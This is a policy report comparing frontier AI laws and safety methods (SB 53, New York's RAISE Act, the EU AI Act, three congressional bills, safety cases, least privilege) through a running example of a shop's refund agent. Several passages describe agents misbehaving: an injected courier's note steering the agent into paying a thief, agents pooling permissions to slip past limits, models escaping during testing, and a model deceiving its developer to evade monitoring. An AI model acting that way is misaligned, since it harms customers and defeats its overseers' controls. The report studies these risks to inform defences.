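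The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), combines a compute test with a revenue test. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model that will take more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about its new models and report critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

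New York made a similar change between the two versions of its RAISE Act. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that lawmakers agreed to replace the original spending test with California's revenue test. Davis Polk notes that the revised act has two tiers and places the most significant duties on large frontier developers.

Revenue alone therefore does not bring a company under either law. SB 53 does not apply to a company that earns $600 million a year if its best model is the earlier example, trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The law still would not apply if the company trained 100 such models, using 9 × 10^26 FLOP in all, and ran them as a team, because the law counts each model's computation separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan nonetheless call this kind of hybrid a sensible intermediate step, since the duties can still concern the whole organisation.

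The duties are light. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer with a weak method can comply by describing it honestly and following it.

The threshold may also become outdated. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the European Commission can amend its figure by delegated act, while SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by January 2027, and the legislature would then have to act on them. The Center would prefer a definition based on capabilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding them would bring new legal duties.

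### Small developers of capable agents

A small company can build a capable agent without training a large model. The vendor of the refund agent buys access to someone else's model and adds a scaffold, so it has no training compute to count. HubSpot is in the same position with Breeze, regardless of its revenue. A start-up that distils a large model into a small one does train a model, but probably with far less than 10^26 operations. The first version of RAISE included distilled models with compute costs above $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

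California's lawmakers acknowledged in the findings at the start of SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary. A federal draft from June 2026 also left most deployers outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to the risks from AI behind the frontier, but they argue that society would still need to watch the largest developers because new dangers will probably appear there first. That is a good reason to use entity-based rules to gather early warnings. Early warnings do not help a customer whose refund went to a thief, however, and a shop should not treat its model supplier's compliance with SB 53 as evidence about its own agent.

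### Triggers in three congressional proposals

Three proposed federal laws were before Congress in early December 2026, and none had passed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in what triggers the duties.

| Proposal | Main trigger | Who tests the model |
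|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The developer wants to release an advanced model, which needs approval | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The developer wants to deploy a model, even if only its own staff will use it | Government evaluators inside the company |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Work on advanced AI, with duties that rose with the developer's size in the July version | Independent organisations |

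The July version of the FRONTIER Act is the closest to an entity-based rule. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the Act's tiers, which covered model cards, audits and incident reports. The MONITOR Act still uses release as its trigger, so it would have the same difficulty as the EU Act with models that escape during testing.

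The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier, before a developer uses a model internally, but a model under test may not have reached that point either. Two of the Act's other provisions fit such a model better. One would make developers liable for harm from unintended actions their models take against third parties, whether or not the models have been released. RubyGems and Hugging Face could have relied on a rule like that. The other provision would let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities, or its inputs to development, may grow.

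*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the act as a set of minimum requirements that states could exceed. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. All three proposals concern advanced models, so each needs a definition of "advanced", and Congress will face the arguments about compute again when it writes one.

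### What developers must report, and how fast

An incident rule applies once something has gone wrong, so its authors can describe the harm and leave the system open. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
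- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

The EU Act's list of serious incidents is wider. It includes deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the instalment agent unlawfully rejected women, its provider might have to report this in the EU, but nobody would have to report it in California.

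| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| RAISE, from 2027 | Frontier developers | New York State | 72 hours |
| EU Act, high-risk systems | Providers | A national authority | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for the most disruptive incidents |
| EU Act, models with systemic risk | Providers | The AI Office | Without undue delay, which the Code of Practice sets at 2 to 15 days |

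SB 53 also requires the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York, a large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

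The thresholds leave out most agent errors. SB 53's $1 billion threshold for property damage equals about 4.2 million refunds of $240 each. A break-in that injured nobody would count only if it caused that much damage or involved deception of a kind the law covers.

### Causation, and how few reports anyone has seen

Under the EU Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Establishing the link is fairly easy with a classifier, because an engineer can run the same input again and see whether the same wrong label comes out.

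For the $240 boots refund, the shop would have to reconstruct everything the agent read, including the courier's note. Suppose it then runs the case 100 times with the note and 100 times without it. If the agent pays the thief 60 times with the note and never without it, the note clearly matters. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model should have resisted the note or the scaffold should have filtered it. If the developer has updated the model since the theft, the results may also be weak evidence about the original payment.

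SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. An agent always acts through other software, so a developer could argue that the scaffold or a tool caused the harm. A better rule for agents would require a report whenever a system takes a serious action that nobody authorised, and leave the investigation to determine the cause. This would produce more reports of minor mistakes, so the rule would need a sensible threshold for "serious".

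AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that three states, California, New York and Illinois, had enacted frontier laws that include incident reporting by October 2026. Nobody outside government can say how many reports California has received, because SB 53 exempts them from public records law. The first annual summary of anonymous, aggregated information is due from January 2027. In the EU, OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach appears to be the only one to become public, and OpenAI filed none for RubyGems. In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and allied organisations complained to Senate leaders that companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

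OpenAI's single report shows that the EU duty can still work after AI systems change form. Lawmakers wrote the duty before agents were in wide use, and it led OpenAI to inform a regulator about something a model did while acting on its own. SB 53 has not yet been tested by such a change, because agents were already common when California passed it.

### Safety cases

On 6 July 1988 the night crew of Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that day workers had removed its safety valve. The explosions and fire killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators show why each platform was safe instead of relying on compliance with detailed rules. Britain made these demonstrations, called safety cases, compulsory offshore in 1992, and its nuclear industry already used them.

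A safety case makes a claim, such as that a platform's crew can escape a fire, then gives an argument for the claim and evidence for each step of the argument. The regulator can challenge any of the three. Because the format doesn't depend on what is being assessed, an operator can use it for a new kind of platform without waiting for new rules.

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) adapted safety cases to AI. Their simplest argument is that a system cannot cause the harm. If it can, the developer may argue that controls would stop it, or that it would behave well without them. In November 2026, OpenAI adopted safety cases as part of its staged internal reviews.

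Suppose the shop claims that wrongful refunds will cost it less than $5,000 a month. It can keep this claim for every version of the system, but it can't reuse the evidence from earlier versions.

| Form | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | An employee decides every refund | Records of how often employees catch wrong labels |
| Chatbot | It has no access to payments | Its permission settings, and tests for false promises |
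| Agent | Limits and a low error rate keep losses small | Simulated returns and hijacking tests |
| Multi-agent system | The group stays within a shared limit | Trials with suppliers' agents |

The agent pays 3,000 refunds a month, each of at most $100, so the claim allows 50 wrongful ones, or about 1.7%. The shop would need about 180 simulated returns without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below that. The chatbot's evidence doesn't help, because its case rested on its inability to pay. The 180 simulated returns also become much less useful when a supplier's agent starts sending messages, because they included no such messages.

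The main danger is that a company writes a persuasive document and stops looking for problems. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard, largely because the people involved assumed an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. Haddon-Cave traced the fire partly to in-flight refuelling equipment added after the Nimrod entered service. A developer that relies on a chatbot's good record after giving it tools would make much the same mistake.

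Offshore operators submit their safety cases to a regulator, whereas OpenAI judges its own. OpenAI's practice is too new for anyone to say whether a case has ever stopped a model. The method would be much more credible if an outside reviewer had the power to reject a case.

### Least privilege

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists principles for designing secure systems. The best known is least privilege, under which every program and user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They were writing about computers shared by many people, but the principle limits what a program can do, and applying it requires no theory of how the program decides.

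Several of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles also suit the refund agent. Access should depend on explicit permission, so the agent can use only the tools the shop has listed. The system should check every access, so the agent's hundredth refund gets the same scrutiny as its first. Important actions should need two keys, as when an employee must approve a large payment. They discuss recording breaches as a partial substitute for preventing them, but warn that a clever intruder could erase the record. The shop should therefore keep the agent's log where the agent cannot write to it.

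Agents don't reliably limit themselves, which Li and Zhao attribute partly to how developers design tools. A narrow tool usually requires details, such as one order number and one amount, while a broad tool may need hardly any, so the easiest tool for the agent to use is often the most powerful. In the research they cite, models chose to abstain in fewer than 1.5% of cases. They favour external software that would check each action the model suggests, then allow it, narrow it or pass it to a person.

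### The refund agent's limits

Suppose the shop sets three limits. The agent may refund at most $100 at a time, it may pay only into the account on the customer's file, and anything else needs an employee's approval.

| Limit | If the shop replaces the model | If agents pool their permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Still works, because the payment software checks it | Three agents can pay $80 each on one $240 order |
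| Account | Still works, and would have stopped the boots theft | One agent changes the account on file and another pays into it |
| Approval | Works if employees read the requests carefully | Agents can split or reroute a payment so that no request reaches an employee |

The first two limits barely depend on which model the shop uses. A $500 refund would still fail if the shop replaced the model overnight or the developer updated it without notice. Approval is a somewhat weaker limit, because a new model may send employees more requests or justify them more persuasively.

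Pooling is harder to prevent. Suppose a service agent may edit customer records and the refund agent may pay the account on file. A thief persuades the service agent to enter a new account number, and the refund agent then pays $100 into it. Both actions satisfy Li and Zhao's condition that an agent stay within the authority it was granted:

auth(a₁) ⊆ A₁ and auth(a₂) ⊆ A₂

The shop never gave anyone permission to pay a stranger, but the two permissions combined allow it. This can happen even if neither agent intends it or knows the other exists.

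The shop can fix some of this by attaching limits to what it wants to protect. A $240 cap on total payments for the boots order applies however many agents take part. A three-day wait after any change of account would give the real customer time to object. The shop can also check what its agents could do with all their permissions combined, and separate any powers that are dangerous together. With ten agents, there would be 45 pairs to check, and a supplier's agents would add permissions that the shop cannot see. Li and Zhao list the passing of authority from an agent to its subagents as an open problem.

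Least privilege also depends on someone knowing what the job requires. This is easy for "refund orders under $100" but very hard for "any back-office task", where broad permissions make the check nearly worthless and narrow ones block useful work. The principle has still done better than most AI-specific rules. It is half a century old, nobody had to amend it for agents, and it shapes how companies build them, for example in HubSpot's tool permissions and the limits on ChatGPT agent's terminal.

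Logs matter most when the limits fail. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers must generally keep those logs for at least six months. A useful log for the refund agent would show what the agent read, which tool it called, whose permission it used and which model version was running. If the shop and its suppliers gave each task a shared reference number, an investigator could also trace the task from one company's agents to another's.

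### How each design could fail

| Design | What it assumes | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The gravest risks come from a few large companies | Small developers that build equally capable agents |
| Incident | Someone notices the harm and can connect it to a system | Missing logs, or many losses too small to report |
| Argument | A critical reader checks that the evidence fits the current system | Old evidence reused after a change, or a company that judges its own case |
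| Permission | Someone can say in advance what the job requires | Very broad tasks, or agents that combine their permissions |

The designs also depend on one another. A developer would need the shop's logs to tell whether its model caused an incident, and a vendor without incident reports from other shops would have to base its safety case mostly on its own simulations. Permissions are the easiest place to start, because a shop can set a refund cap today without a new law or its suppliers' consent.
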